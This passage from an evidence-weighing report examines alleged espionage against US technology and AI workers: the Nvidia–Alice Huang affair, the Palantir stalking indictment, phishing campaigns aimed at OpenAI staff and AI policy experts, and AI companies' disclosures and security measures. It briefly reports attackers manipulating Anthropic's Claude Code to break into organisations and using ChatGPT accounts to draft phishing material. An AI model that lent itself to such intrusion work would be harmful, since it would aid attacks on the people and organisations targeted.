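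Xinhua also reports that the FBI, in recent briefings, assessed that no US intelligence identifies Alice Huang as an officer or asset of a Chinese intelligence service. This is potentially the most important statement in the affair, because the FBI is responsible for counterintelligence investigations and its assessment contradicts the Times's sources. But Xinhua names no FBI official and does not describe the briefings, and the Chinese state, which runs Xinhua, has an obvious interest in the answer. Even if the report is accurate, it means only that the FBI lacks evidence that she was a spy, not that it concluded she wasn't.

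News outlets have also described the central allegation in different ways. According to Deutscher's summary of the Times report, Alice Huang had been trying to gather information for China. According to China Money Network's summary, US agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. Deccan Chronicle's *Who is Alice Huang, Chinese Executive Accused of Spying on Nvidia CEO?* (2026) reports the Times's claim that Beijing had recruited her to collect intelligence on the Nvidia boss. Evidence that she tried to collect information would not prove that she succeeded or that anyone had recruited her to do it.

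A headline has distorted Jensen Huang's denial in the same way. In a five-page statement, he told the committee chairs that during his dealings with Alice Huang he did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy. Morales (2026) reported this under the headline *Jensen Huang says he didn’t know Alice Huang was a spy*, which presupposes that she was one.

### The replies

Alice Huang does not seem to have answered the allegations publicly. *Megaspeed* (Viviani, 2026) reports that the company said in mid-November that she had not worked there for over a year. This does not address the earlier period, when she dealt with Nvidia for the company. On the smuggling allegations, Megaspeed stands by its December 2025 statement that inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers.

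Singapore reportedly detained Alice Huang in 2025. Its authorities have confirmed only an inquiry into Megaspeed over corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers, so the reported detention does not by itself support the spying claim.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the first report as groundless speculation on 30 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). It repeated the denial after Jensen Huang's letter, according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). On 12 November, Beijing accused the United States of using false spying claims as a pretext for a technological "blockade", according to The New Indian Express' *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026). The ministry would presumably deny the allegation whether or not it was true, so these replies are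 very weak evidence.

### What nobody has established

There is no public proof that an intelligence service directed the relationship at any point. In *Alice Huang*, Shum (2026), who spent more than two decades in business in China, suspects that Huang was mainly a commercial fixer, someone who arranges deals and may act as a front for other people's interests. Shum relies on Chinese-language investigations of Huang's earlier career, which found a series of complicated transactions with intermediaries and layers of ownership.

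Shum's explanation is plausible, since anyone who bought Nvidia chips on that scale had a strong commercial reason to get close to the company's chief executive. But Chinese intelligence could still have played a role by asking a well-connected businesswoman for reports once she knew him. The first meetings would then have been ordinary business, and outsiders could hardly identify when the later intelligence approach began.

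It is also not established that any secrets were passed on. Jensen Huang told the committee chairs that he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. His statement is some evidence, but people who are being skilfully cultivated may not notice what they give away. The board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised Nvidia's secrets or national security, but it said this on the day it opened its investigation. Nvidia has also said that customers such as Megaspeed receive ordinary business information and no trade secrets.

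China could have benefited without learning any secrets. A later Times report, summarised in *Nvidia Launches Independent Probe Into CEO Jensen Huang Over Extramarital Affair* (2026), alleged that Alice Huang might also have tried to lobby for looser US limits on chip exports. According to Yildirim, the technology publication The Information reported that the relationship had helped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reach Chinese companies. Jensen Huang has said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed diverted no chips to China. If the chip reports are right, the case may mainly concern export controls.

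Jensen Huang also said that the US government never gave him a defensive briefing about her, which is a warning to a possible target of a foreign intelligence service. This is surprising if unnamed officials suspected her strongly enough to brief the president in 2025. They may have kept quiet to protect their surveillance, or the suspicion may have been too weak to act on. In *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, but that some executives complain that companies often help the government without getting help in return.

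### The Palantir indictment

On 18 November 2026 the Justice Department announced the indictment of Igor D'iu, a Russian national. The court papers do not name the company whose employees he allegedly followed, but Bloomberg and NBC News identified it as Palantir.

The filings allege that people who told D'iu they were working for "the Motherland" recruited him over Telegram. He entered the United States illegally from Mexico in the summer of 2026. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports that he photographed employees' laptop screens at two cafés near Palantir's office in Palo Alto. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely, to collect data from any employees in range. The filings do not state whether the handlers obtained any data.

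The assignments later extended to employees' homes. The handlers sent "target packages" on employees, including an executive, with home addresses, relatives, career histories and assessments of strengths and weaknesses. D'iu's tasks included knocking on doors disguised as a food delivery driver to check who lived there. On 3 September he allegedly followed a woman for nearly 30 miles from the office towards San Francisco, through illegal turns and a red light, until she called the police. He told officers he had wanted to ask her on a date. When FBI agents searched his home in October, they found employee dossiers, forged documents and about $18,000 in cash.

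The four charges are conspiracy to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as such an agent without notifying the attorney general, interstate stalking, and identity-document fraud. The second charge carries up to ten years in prison. D'iu has been in custody since at least 2 November, and no jury has heard the case.

This case looks stronger than those against Ding and Alfozan as evidence of who was behind the contact. Prosecutors have charged D'iu with acting for a foreign government, so they must prove that link to convict him on that count. The affidavit cites messages from his handlers, three cash payments of $15,000 each and his statements to investigators.

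Still, D'iu may know only what strangers on Telegram told him. The couriers who paid him confirmed his identity using the serial numbers of dollar bills, but Russian money-laundering networks also do this, so it is not specific evidence of an intelligence service. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, said that the Russian government had recruited, directed and funded D'iu, but his similar claim about Ding and China went further than prosecutors could prove.

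The alleged motive was Palantir's help to Ukraine, whose forces use the company's software. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026) quotes the prosecution's description of a state-sponsored operation to "target and harass" employees because of that help. D'iu gave investigators the same explanation. None of the reported allegations concerns AI secrets.

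The reports also describe no attempt to befriend an employee or ask one for information. They describe a fake delivery driver coming to the door, but only to confirm an address. Prosecutors allege surveillance, harassment and an attempt to collect data from nearby devices. The notes on relatives and weaknesses are more ambiguous, because an intelligence service might also want them before trying to recruit someone. But a service hoping to recruit an employee would be unlikely to chase her until she called the police.

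### From executives and contractors to AI researchers

If the accusers are right about both cases, China cultivated the head of a leading American technology company, and Russia sent a man to watch technology workers in Silicon Valley, where many AI researchers also live and work. The best argument for extending the cases to AI researchers is that they would show both willingness and means. Using the same methods on researchers would require no new skills and little money, since D'iu's three payments total $45,000. Researchers also know things that a state might find hard to learn any other way.

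Some evidence also suggests interest in researchers themselves. Martin and Heijmans (2026), in *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying*, place the Nvidia affair in what governments describe as a worldwide Chinese effort. One of their examples comes from Germany, where prosecutors allege that a married couple posed as interpreters and car-industry employees to cultivate professors of AI, computer science and aerospace. Some of the professors allegedly went to China and gave paid, supposedly civilian lectures to state arms companies. The German targets were academics, so this case fails the third test as well, but its targets and method are closer to the question than anything at Nvidia or Palantir.

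The best argument against applying these cases to frontier AI staff is that the targets were unusual. Jensen Huang ran a company whose chips China wanted and could not freely buy, and the president listened to him on export rules. Palantir's employees worked for a company that was helping one side in a war. Neither reason for targeting them applies to a typical researcher on a model-training team. Huang is also easier to meet under a business pretext than a researcher is, because Nvidia says he talks with thousands of customers' executives every year. A state that wants AI know-how can also try to hire researchers openly or break into a company's computers, which may be easier than cultivating someone for months.

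On balance, the cases are better evidence of what foreign services might do than of whom they choose. If a jury convicts D'iu of acting for Russia, there would be more reason to think that states run operations against technology workers in California. The Nvidia affair should count for much less, because it is still unclear whether there was a spy. Neither case is evidence that a service has singled out researchers at frontier AI companies. A conviction in the German case would be more useful on that point, although it would still concern professors.

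## How well documented are the deceptive e-mails sent to AI experts?

Deceptive e-mails are among the best-documented contacts in the public record, because the messages and files survive and outsiders can compare them. In May 2024 hackers wrote to a handful of people connected to a leading US AI company, and OpenAI later confirmed that its staff were the targets of such e-mails. In 2026 another group wrote to US experts on AI policy, once posing as an Anthropic employee. The published evidence about who sent the e-mails is weaker. In both cases it points towards China, but it does not identify the senders or tie them to an intelligence service.

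### What an e-mail leaves behind

As far as the public knows, the main evidence of what the woman at the gym said to the Google engineer is his memory. By contrast, an e-mail leaves a record of its text, the sender's address, the time and often an attachment. Anyone with a copy of the attachment can compute its digital fingerprint, a short code that is practically unique to that file. Two companies can compare fingerprints to tell whether they received the same file without sharing it. The senders' web addresses and servers also leave traces, such as which other addresses once shared a machine.

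For its *Security Brief* of May 2024, Proofpoint, a firm that protects companies' e-mail, used these traces to compare an attachment sent to AI experts with files described in November 2023 by Cisco Talos, the network company Cisco's security research group. Parts of the two were nearly identical, including their falsified dates. The server for controlling infected computers was new, but its web address had briefly shared a machine with an address already linked to the group behind the earlier files. Proofpoint concluded that the same group was responsible, and published the fingerprints so that others could search their own records.

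Outsiders can check much less about the recipients, because security firms usually withhold their names. But in both the 2024 and 2026 cases, someone other than Proofpoint later confirmed the contact.

### One campaign against OpenAI, reported twice

The 2024 sender used a free e-mail account and posed as a user having problems with an AI tool. The message asked for contact with "technical personnel" and had an attachment that supposedly described the problems. Opening it would have installed a program that records keystrokes and copies files. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently directly connected to one "leading" US AI organisation, which it did not name. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* called such precise and limited targeting rare.

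In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had emailed some OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses (OpenAI, *SweetSpecter*, 2024). The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support.

The Proofpoint and OpenAI reports almost certainly describe the same campaign, though news summaries can make them sound like two. The month, the pretext, the malicious program and the name of the attachment all match. Proofpoint called the group UNK_SweetSpecter, and OpenAI credited Proofpoint for its image of the e-mail. OpenAI's report therefore confirms Proofpoint's from the target's side.

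OpenAI's statement is valuable confirmation because OpenAI knows who its employees are, whereas Proofpoint had worked out the recipients' connection to the AI organisation from public information. This on-the-record statement means that the campaign passes the third test.

OpenAI also reported that its security systems had kept the messages out of corporate inboxes, and it described the attempts as failed. It did not separately say what happened to the messages sent to private e-mail accounts, which its filters do not cover. It could have asked the employees it believed were targets, since it had contacted them.

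OpenAI then found, in data only it could see, a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure as the e-mail campaign. The users asked for help with finding software flaws and writing code. They also asked which themes would interest government employees, and requested variations on a job recruitment message. That last request is a small sign that the group also used or planned to use fake recruiters, though OpenAI did not say whom the message was for.

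The group's aim in targeting OpenAI can only be inferred. Proofpoint thought it was probably after non-public information about generative AI, given the choice of recipients, the AI-themed pretext and the request for technical staff. Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American plans to restrict Chinese access to generative AI. The timing is little help in establishing the motive, because Proofpoint first observed the files that same day. The hackers must have prepared them earlier, so the Reuters report can hardly have prompted the campaign, although the hackers may already have known that restrictions were coming.

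The campaign was mostly hacking rather than an intelligence approach, because the sender wanted an employee to open a file. The request for technical staff was a little closer to an intelligence approach, since it could have led to a conversation with someone who knew more.

### The 2026 e-mails to policy experts

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), published around 1 October, is about a group the firm calls TA419. The fullest press account is Otto's *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (2026). In February 2026, the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and e-mailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, asking for feedback on the US military's use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, then a very controversial subject.

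In a second campaign, which began on 8 July, the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office, and later as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. According to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026), the e-mails invited people to sit on an invented "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a Senate committee's report on AI export controls.

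The first messages contained neither a password request nor a link to a sign-in page. Only people who replied received a link, to a fake Microsoft page that could capture their login even if they used two-step verification. Holding back the link gave the sender an advantage over the 2024 group, because a polite invitation with nothing attached is harder for a security filter to recognise. It also makes the July e-mails look more like cultivation, although the sender had to keep the target's trust only until the target clicked the link.

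Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of think tanks, universities and law firms, and would not name them. Reuters identified one, Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler told Reuters, in a story KSL published as *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, that the invitation from "Parker" had felt slightly off. After checking with others in the field, he realised it came from an impostor. The real Parker said Engler was one of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July.

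With these two accounts, the July campaign easily passes the first test. The think-tank analyst who received the February message has given no comparable public confirmation. Proofpoint did not say whether the group got into anyone's account.

Neither campaign passes the third test, because none of the known recipients worked for a frontier AI company. The group that impersonated an Anthropic employee could have taken the name from a public website, and nobody has reported that it wrote to Anthropic's staff. The choice of name suggests that the group expected a policy analyst to answer someone senior at Anthropic, but it is weak evidence that the group wanted Anthropic's own secrets.

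Some coverage was unclear about who was targeted. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) mentions AI companies in its headline and opening sentence, but the body of the article lists universities, think tanks and law firms.

Proofpoint's judgement of the motive also changed when it was repeated. The firm told Reuters that the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone", which allows for an interest in both. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, left out "alone" and so reported an interest in policy instead of technology.

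The February message is perhaps the closest of these e-mails to an intelligence approach. If the think-tank analyst had sent back a candid page on the military's use of Claude, the sender would have gained useful information even before stealing a password. Whether the analyst replied is not public.

### What "China-aligned" means

Analysts usually begin by grouping attacks that share tools, servers and habits, and naming the group. Proofpoint starts the name with "UNK_" until it has observed the group enough to assign a "TA" number. The name TA419 therefore means that Proofpoint has seen enough of the group's activity to track it with some confidence, though the firm may not know who the members are.

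Next, analysts judge where the group comes from and whose interests it serves. For the 2024 campaign, the main clue was traces of Chinese in the group's earlier campaigns. Proofpoint found these, as Cisco Talos had before it, but had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. It also wrote that it could not attribute the campaigns "with high confidence" to a specific state objective.

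The malicious program is weak evidence of who sent the e-mails or why. It is a modified version of an older tool that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use but that no single group owns. Cisco Talos later cited the AI case as a sign that the modified version was being used against a wider range of industries, so its presence is little guide to a sender's purpose.

Proofpoint linked TA419 to China based on the types of malicious software it used, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which fit the priorities of Chinese intelligence. If analysts attribute a group to China partly because it writes to AI policy experts, those e-mails cannot serve as independent proof that China is interested in such experts. The argument is less circular than it might be, because Proofpoint had followed the group since at least April 2025, and in that time the group had targeted defence contractors,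 think tanks, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

Several phrases in these reports sound alike but claim different things.

| Phrase | Where it appears | What it claims | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chinese-speaking" | Axios on the 2024 campaign | The hackers probably use Chinese | Where they are and whom they work for |
| "Suspected China-based" | OpenAI on the same campaign | They are probably in China | Whether they work for the state |
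| "China-aligned" | Proofpoint on TA419 | Their activity fits Chinese state interests | Whether the state directs, pays or merely buys from them |
| "Chinese Government-linked" | A joint advisory by the FBI and other agencies on different attacks | They have a connection to the government | Which agency gave the orders, if any did |

The description of the 2024 group became firmer between May and October, changing from Chinese speakers to people probably based in China. OpenAI did not publish the reason. It wrote that the ChatGPT accounts "likely" belonged to the group, citing an assessment from "a credible source", so readers have to rely on that source's judgement for this link. The headline of Fiegerman (2024), *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, is firmer than the text, which describes "apparent ties to China" and notes that China has repeatedly denied such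 allegations.

A year later, OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) used similar language about other accounts, describing "hallmarks consistent with" Chinese intelligence requirements, including the use of Chinese and an interest in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. It also had a more specific link, because the e-mail address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly sent deceptive messages. This is good evidence that the account and the messages belong together, but it doesn't show who was paying.

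Public attributions can go further. SecurityWeek reports that another group, which Proofpoint tracks as TA415, operates from Chengdu as a private government contractor called Chengdu 404. US prosecutors charged people connected with that company in 2020, so readers can compare the security firm's judgement with an indictment. In the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), agencies from seven countries linked a series of attacks to the Chinese government and said the Integrity Technology Group had enabled them. The public reports on SweetSpecter and TA419 include no company name, indictment or government finding of this kind.

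A Chinese state connection is still a reasonable guess in both cases. Criminals who want money have little reason to target a few policy experts and would normally write to far more people. But a contractor hoping to sell what it found, or a company seeking a rival's secrets, would fit the 2024 evidence about as well as an intelligence service. A commercial motive is less likely for the 2026 campaigns, since think-tank analysts have few secrets that a company would buy. The evidence on the second test is suggestive for both groups and somewhat better for TA419.

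### Why the numbers are hard to use

The figure of fewer than ten targets, given for both the 2024 campaign and the recent TA419 activity, includes only those Proofpoint could detect. A security firm learns of an attack mainly when it reaches a customer or when another investigator shares evidence, as a security team at Yahoo did in 2024. The firm may never see messages sent to private accounts or through networking sites. The number of targets could therefore be higher, and a campaign against a company that uses another supplier could be missed entirely. Firms that sell protection also have a commercial reason to publicise what they find.

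Research on a different set of victims shows that one organisation's findings can give a misleading picture of whom a group is targeting. *Tall Tales*, by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes a group that has impersonated people and technology companies since April 2025 to deceive Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists abroad. Proofpoint had documented the same infrastructure, but in e-mails to other kinds of targets.

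An e-mail with an AI theme is not necessarily espionage either. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that imitate ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other AI products to steal passwords, commit fraud or infect computers. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports about 7.6 billion deceptive e-mails detected in three months. An AI researcher who receives a fake ChatGPT notice is probably one of many recipients. The 2024 e-mails stood out because they were few and all the recipients seemed connected to the same organisation.

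In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to China were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies, according to The Washington Times (2026). The percentage is a share of attacks that CrowdStrike had already attributed to states, so it does not measure how likely an AI employee is to receive a deceptive message. "Technology companies" also includes far more firms than the few that develop frontier models.

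CrowdStrike also reported that one campaign by a group it calls Murky Panda had affected more than 340 organisations in the United States. That campaign tried common passwords on many accounts, which requires no contact with employees. The figures support the claim that hackers linked to China often attack American technology companies, and CrowdStrike believes they are after AI. The figures cannot be added to the few e-mails sent to OpenAI's staff to give a total number of intelligence approaches.

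## What have the AI companies themselves said?

AI companies say openly that they expect foreign spies to target their technology and staff, but they have published very little about actual contacts. The two most specific statements come from OpenAI, which confirmed that SweetSpecter had e-mailed its employees, and from Anthropic, which told investors in November 2026 that job applicants with false identities had targeted the company. Neither company tied these contacts to an intelligence service. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft do not appear to have said on the record that a foreign service approached any of their AI staff.

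Newspapers have reported much more than the companies have said publicly, mainly about precautions such as staff warnings, closed offices and security hires. Those reports rely largely on unnamed sources.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Before a company first sells shares to the US public, it must file a registration statement describing its business, its finances and the risks to investors. Anthropic submitted its statement on 26 October 2026. According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), the statement described model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later. In the amended text, as quoted by Constantin, the company wrote that "we have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by people seeking jobs under false identities. It also warned, in Constantin's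 paraphrase, that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

"Have been" carries more weight than "could" in a registration statement, because investors can sue if the statement contains a false claim about something important or misleads them by omission. Facebook faced a similar problem over its annual report, which described the misuse of users' data as something that could happen. In 2023 a US appeals court let investors sue over the wording, because Facebook knew when it filed the report that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without ruling on the question.

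Lawyers therefore have good reason to write "have been" once something has happened, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent attempts that might worry buyers. So people with false identities probably applied for jobs there. But the quoted passage gives no numbers, dates or countries, and it does not make clear whether Anthropic hired any of them.

The same reasoning gives weak evidence about pressure on existing staff. If Anthropic had known of a serious case in which a state pressured an employee, its lawyers would have had a reason to write that this had happened, not just that it "could". But a minor or unconfirmed contact would probably not matter enough to investors to need a mention, so "could" is compatible with any number of suspicious messages, and even with an encounter like the one at the New York gym.

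Risk sections also tend to list everything, since a company is more likely to be sued over a risk it left out than one it included. Anthropic's section runs to 93 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One listed risk is that the US government might respond to the company's positions on AI policy with "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as Rahman (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that such documents are mostly boilerplate, but that the important parts still matter.

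The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, does not vouch for what companies write either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy or adequacy. The statement about false identities therefore rests on the company's word, though the company could be sued if the statement is false.

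Zhou reports that, in the same filing, Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-supported group was behind a hacking campaign in September 2025. The group had manipulated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into roughly 30 organisations. But the sentence about false identities, as quoted, does not name a state. Anthropic may not have known who was behind the applicants, or may have seen no benefit in naming them.

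### Applicants who want a salary

Many people who apply for technology jobs under a false name want the wages. US authorities have warned since May 2022 that IT workers acting for North Korea use false identities to get remote jobs and send their pay to the regime. The New York State Bar Association's *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* cites official estimates that these schemes have brought in $250 million to $600 million a year worldwide since 2018.

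Christina Chapman, for example, kept companies' laptops at her home in Arizona so that workers abroad, using stolen American identities, appeared to be in the United States. The scheme generated more than $17 million, according to *Laptop Farms Highlight Identity Fraud Risks Of Remote Work* (2026), a note by the law firm Foley. Foley adds that AI-generated identities and faked video interviews are making fraudulent applications cheaper and more convincing.

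Frontier AI companies pay very well, so they would attract North Korean applicants even if those applicants had no interest in AI. But a person who takes a job for the wages may also obtain secrets. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some North Korean workers had copied their employers' code and demanded money for it.

Even if some of Anthropic's false applicants worked for a state, their applications alone would not be intelligence approaches. An impostor who got a job and then cultivated colleagues for an intelligence service would be making such an approach, but there is no public report of this at a frontier AI company.

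### What executives and spokespeople have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known remarks by an executive at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in March 2025. He said some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of "a few lines of code". He was sure people were trying to steal them and thought they "may be succeeding". He also referred to China's record of large-scale industrial espionage.

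Amodei did not describe an incident or say how the thieves were operating. An employee could memorize a secret only a few lines long, which makes staff an obvious target, but a hacker could also copy it. His remarks seem to be an inference from the value of the secrets and from what China has done elsewhere, though an informed one, since he presumably sees what Anthropic's security team reports.

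He also had a policy to promote. That month Anthropic urged the US government to set up channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to share information about threats, and the company had long supported tighter limits on chip exports to China. But the remark was not pure advocacy, because saying that thieves may be succeeding in stealing the industry's secrets doesn't make an AI company look good.

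The website The State of AI argues that warnings about AI's dangers carried little risk for Anthropic for years and helped its reputation, whereas the company is liable for what it writes in a prospectus. The article is about AI as a threat to humanity, but the argument also applies to warnings about spies. The filing's short "have been" is therefore better evidence than Amodei's more dramatic remarks, although the filing covers only job applicants.

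In other on-the-record statements, the companies confirm that they take precautions but don't mention any contact by intelligence services. In November 2026 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it took the protection of its technology, data and people seriously and "as a matter of national importance". According to Constantin, Anthropic told the newspaper that it used strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. OpenAI has spoken publicly about the recording device that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly planted, but has not said that a foreign service recruited him.

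### Staff warnings and closed offices

Reports of tighter security go back at least to June 2024, when the Financial Times wrote that Google, OpenAI and other companies had stepped up their screening of staff and applicants because of Chinese espionage. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, a backer of xAI, had encouraged the companies it invests in to do the same.

In July 2025 the newspaper described a broader overhaul at OpenAI, citing people close to the company. OpenAI had begun to keep some of its technology on computers with no connection to the outside world, and required fingerprint scans for certain rooms. It also used "tenting", which means that only people admitted to a project may know about or discuss it. The overhaul had reportedly sped up after January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI accused it of building by copying OpenAI's own.

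The warnings about seduction became public in October 2026, after Alfozan's arrest. dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), a German news agency's summary of a newspaper report, reported that OpenAI had warned employees that spies might target them, including through sexual advances. The Korea Daily, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes training about Russian operatives who sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then alternated female and male agents to find out what worked. AI companies also told staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners could not pass on what was on them.

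The Korea Daily's account is second-hand and imprecise, since it gives the accused man's name as "Al-Forjan" and his age as 30. But if its description of the training is right, OpenAI used old diplomatic cases to teach its staff about honeypots. A trainer with a recent example from an AI company would normally want to use it, because employees would find it more convincing. OpenAI may have had no such example, or may have had one that it did not want hundreds of employees to repeat.

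Constantin's summary of the Financial Times report of 24 November 2026 mixes claims from unnamed sources with facts that anyone can check. OpenAI had hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. Meta's superintelligence laboratory had a building in Menlo Park that was closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit. The newspaper's source for each company's plans was a person familiar with them.

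The senior appointments are easier to confirm. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025, whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

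Most recently, the New York Times reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all issued advice to staff that year about their social lives, according to IANS. The advice included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies had discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad.

### What a precaution proves

A warning or a new security team shows that a company thinks approaches are likely enough to spend money guarding against them. It does not show that one took place, since a company would probably tighten its security whether it had caught a spy or only read about the Nvidia affair. Such measures are therefore some evidence of past approaches, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many other reasons the companies had for taking precautions.

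Rivals can copy a model without approaching its developer's staff. They send the model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of doing this since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. OpenAI reportedly sped up its security overhaul for a similar reason.

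Leaks and theft by staff are another concern. The Korea Daily reports that Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out, to look for suspicious behaviour in employees' access to documents. Anthropic requires several employees to authorise access to its core datasets. Both measures would make sense even without a threat from foreign intelligence services. Tenting also protects a product from journalists and competitors before its launch.

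Anthropic's security strategy also includes monitoring activism as a potential threat, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026). The headline is more sensational than the article's summary, which describes an attempt to deal with threats early while keeping public trust. A new hire with a background in intelligence could well spend more time on threats to the company's offices than on foreign spies.

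Investors and insurers may also ask for better security. Sequoia's advice is direct evidence of pressure from an investor, and Anthropic also had the incentive of a stock-market listing. Pressure from insurers is plausible, but no public evidence shows that it led to any of these measures.

Government briefings could also explain the warnings. According to IANS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed US agencies to partner with willing AI companies to protect their technology, including by helping to vet staff. An agency that had seen fake recruiters in the defence industry might well advise an AI company to expect them. The company would then warn its staff in good faith, without having found a case among them.

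Companies may know of approaches and keep them private, as they have done with some security incidents. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI. The company told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, which learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. Executives reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The anonymous engineer's account suggests that Google handled the gym encounter similarly.

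Some precautions are better evidence than others that a company fears personal approaches to its staff. Turnstiles and closed buildings work against thieves, leakers and curious colleagues, so they are weak evidence of which of these worried the company. Advice about hotel bars would do nothing against distillation, and it is fairly strong evidence that security teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take honeypots seriously. However, the teams could have learned to do so from other industries or from their own employees' reports.

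Hiring figures have the same weakness. The rise in counterintelligence hires that Ma counted at Anthropic may reflect a growing threat, but it may also have happened because the company was hiring quickly in every department and preparing to sell shares.

### What the companies have not published

No frontier AI company appears to have published how many suspicious contacts its employees reported, how many its security team confirmed, how the contacts were made, which states it suspected, or how many applicants with false identities it hired. The nearest thing to a figure comes from a member of Google's security team, who told the New York Times that suspected honeypot incidents had nearly doubled over the past year. Without a starting number, this could mean a rise from two incidents to four or from 50 to 100.

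Anthropic publishes a lot about other threats. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company dealt with between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and illicit distillation. All of the cases concern people who misused its models. Approaches to its staff are outside the report's scope.

Companies can publish such numbers. In December 2025 Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean operatives from joining since April 2024. The figure depends on Amazon's judgement of who was North Korean, but it gives outsiders a rough sense of scale.

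The companies have stayed silent partly because they are not required to disclose approaches to their staff. SEC rules require listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that would matter to investors, but these rules cover only incidents involving a company's information systems. Microsoft, for example, disclosed under them in January 2024 that Russian state hackers had read emails of some of its senior leaders. Inviting an employee to lunch does not compromise those systems, and one invitation is unlikely to affect a company's share price.

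Speaking publicly also carries risks. A company that calls someone a spy on weak evidence may face a defamation suit, and one that singles out employees or applicants by nationality may face a discrimination claim. The FBI may ask the company to stay silent while it investigates. Details of how a security team spotted an approach would help others avoid detection, and employees may not report a private encounter if they expect the company to publish it. Disclosure could also put off customers, who trust these companies with their data, and recruits, who may not want a job where spies might approach them.

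But some of the companies would benefit from publishing a well-documented case. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and closer work with the intelligence agencies, and it publicised the 2025 hacking campaign, which supports both. An approach to its staff that it could firmly attribute to a foreign service would support them just as well. Anthropic has not published one, which is weak evidence that it has no case it could prove, though an FBI request to keep quiet would explain the silence equally well.

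## What do counterintelligence agencies say, and do their warnings and figures cover AI staff?

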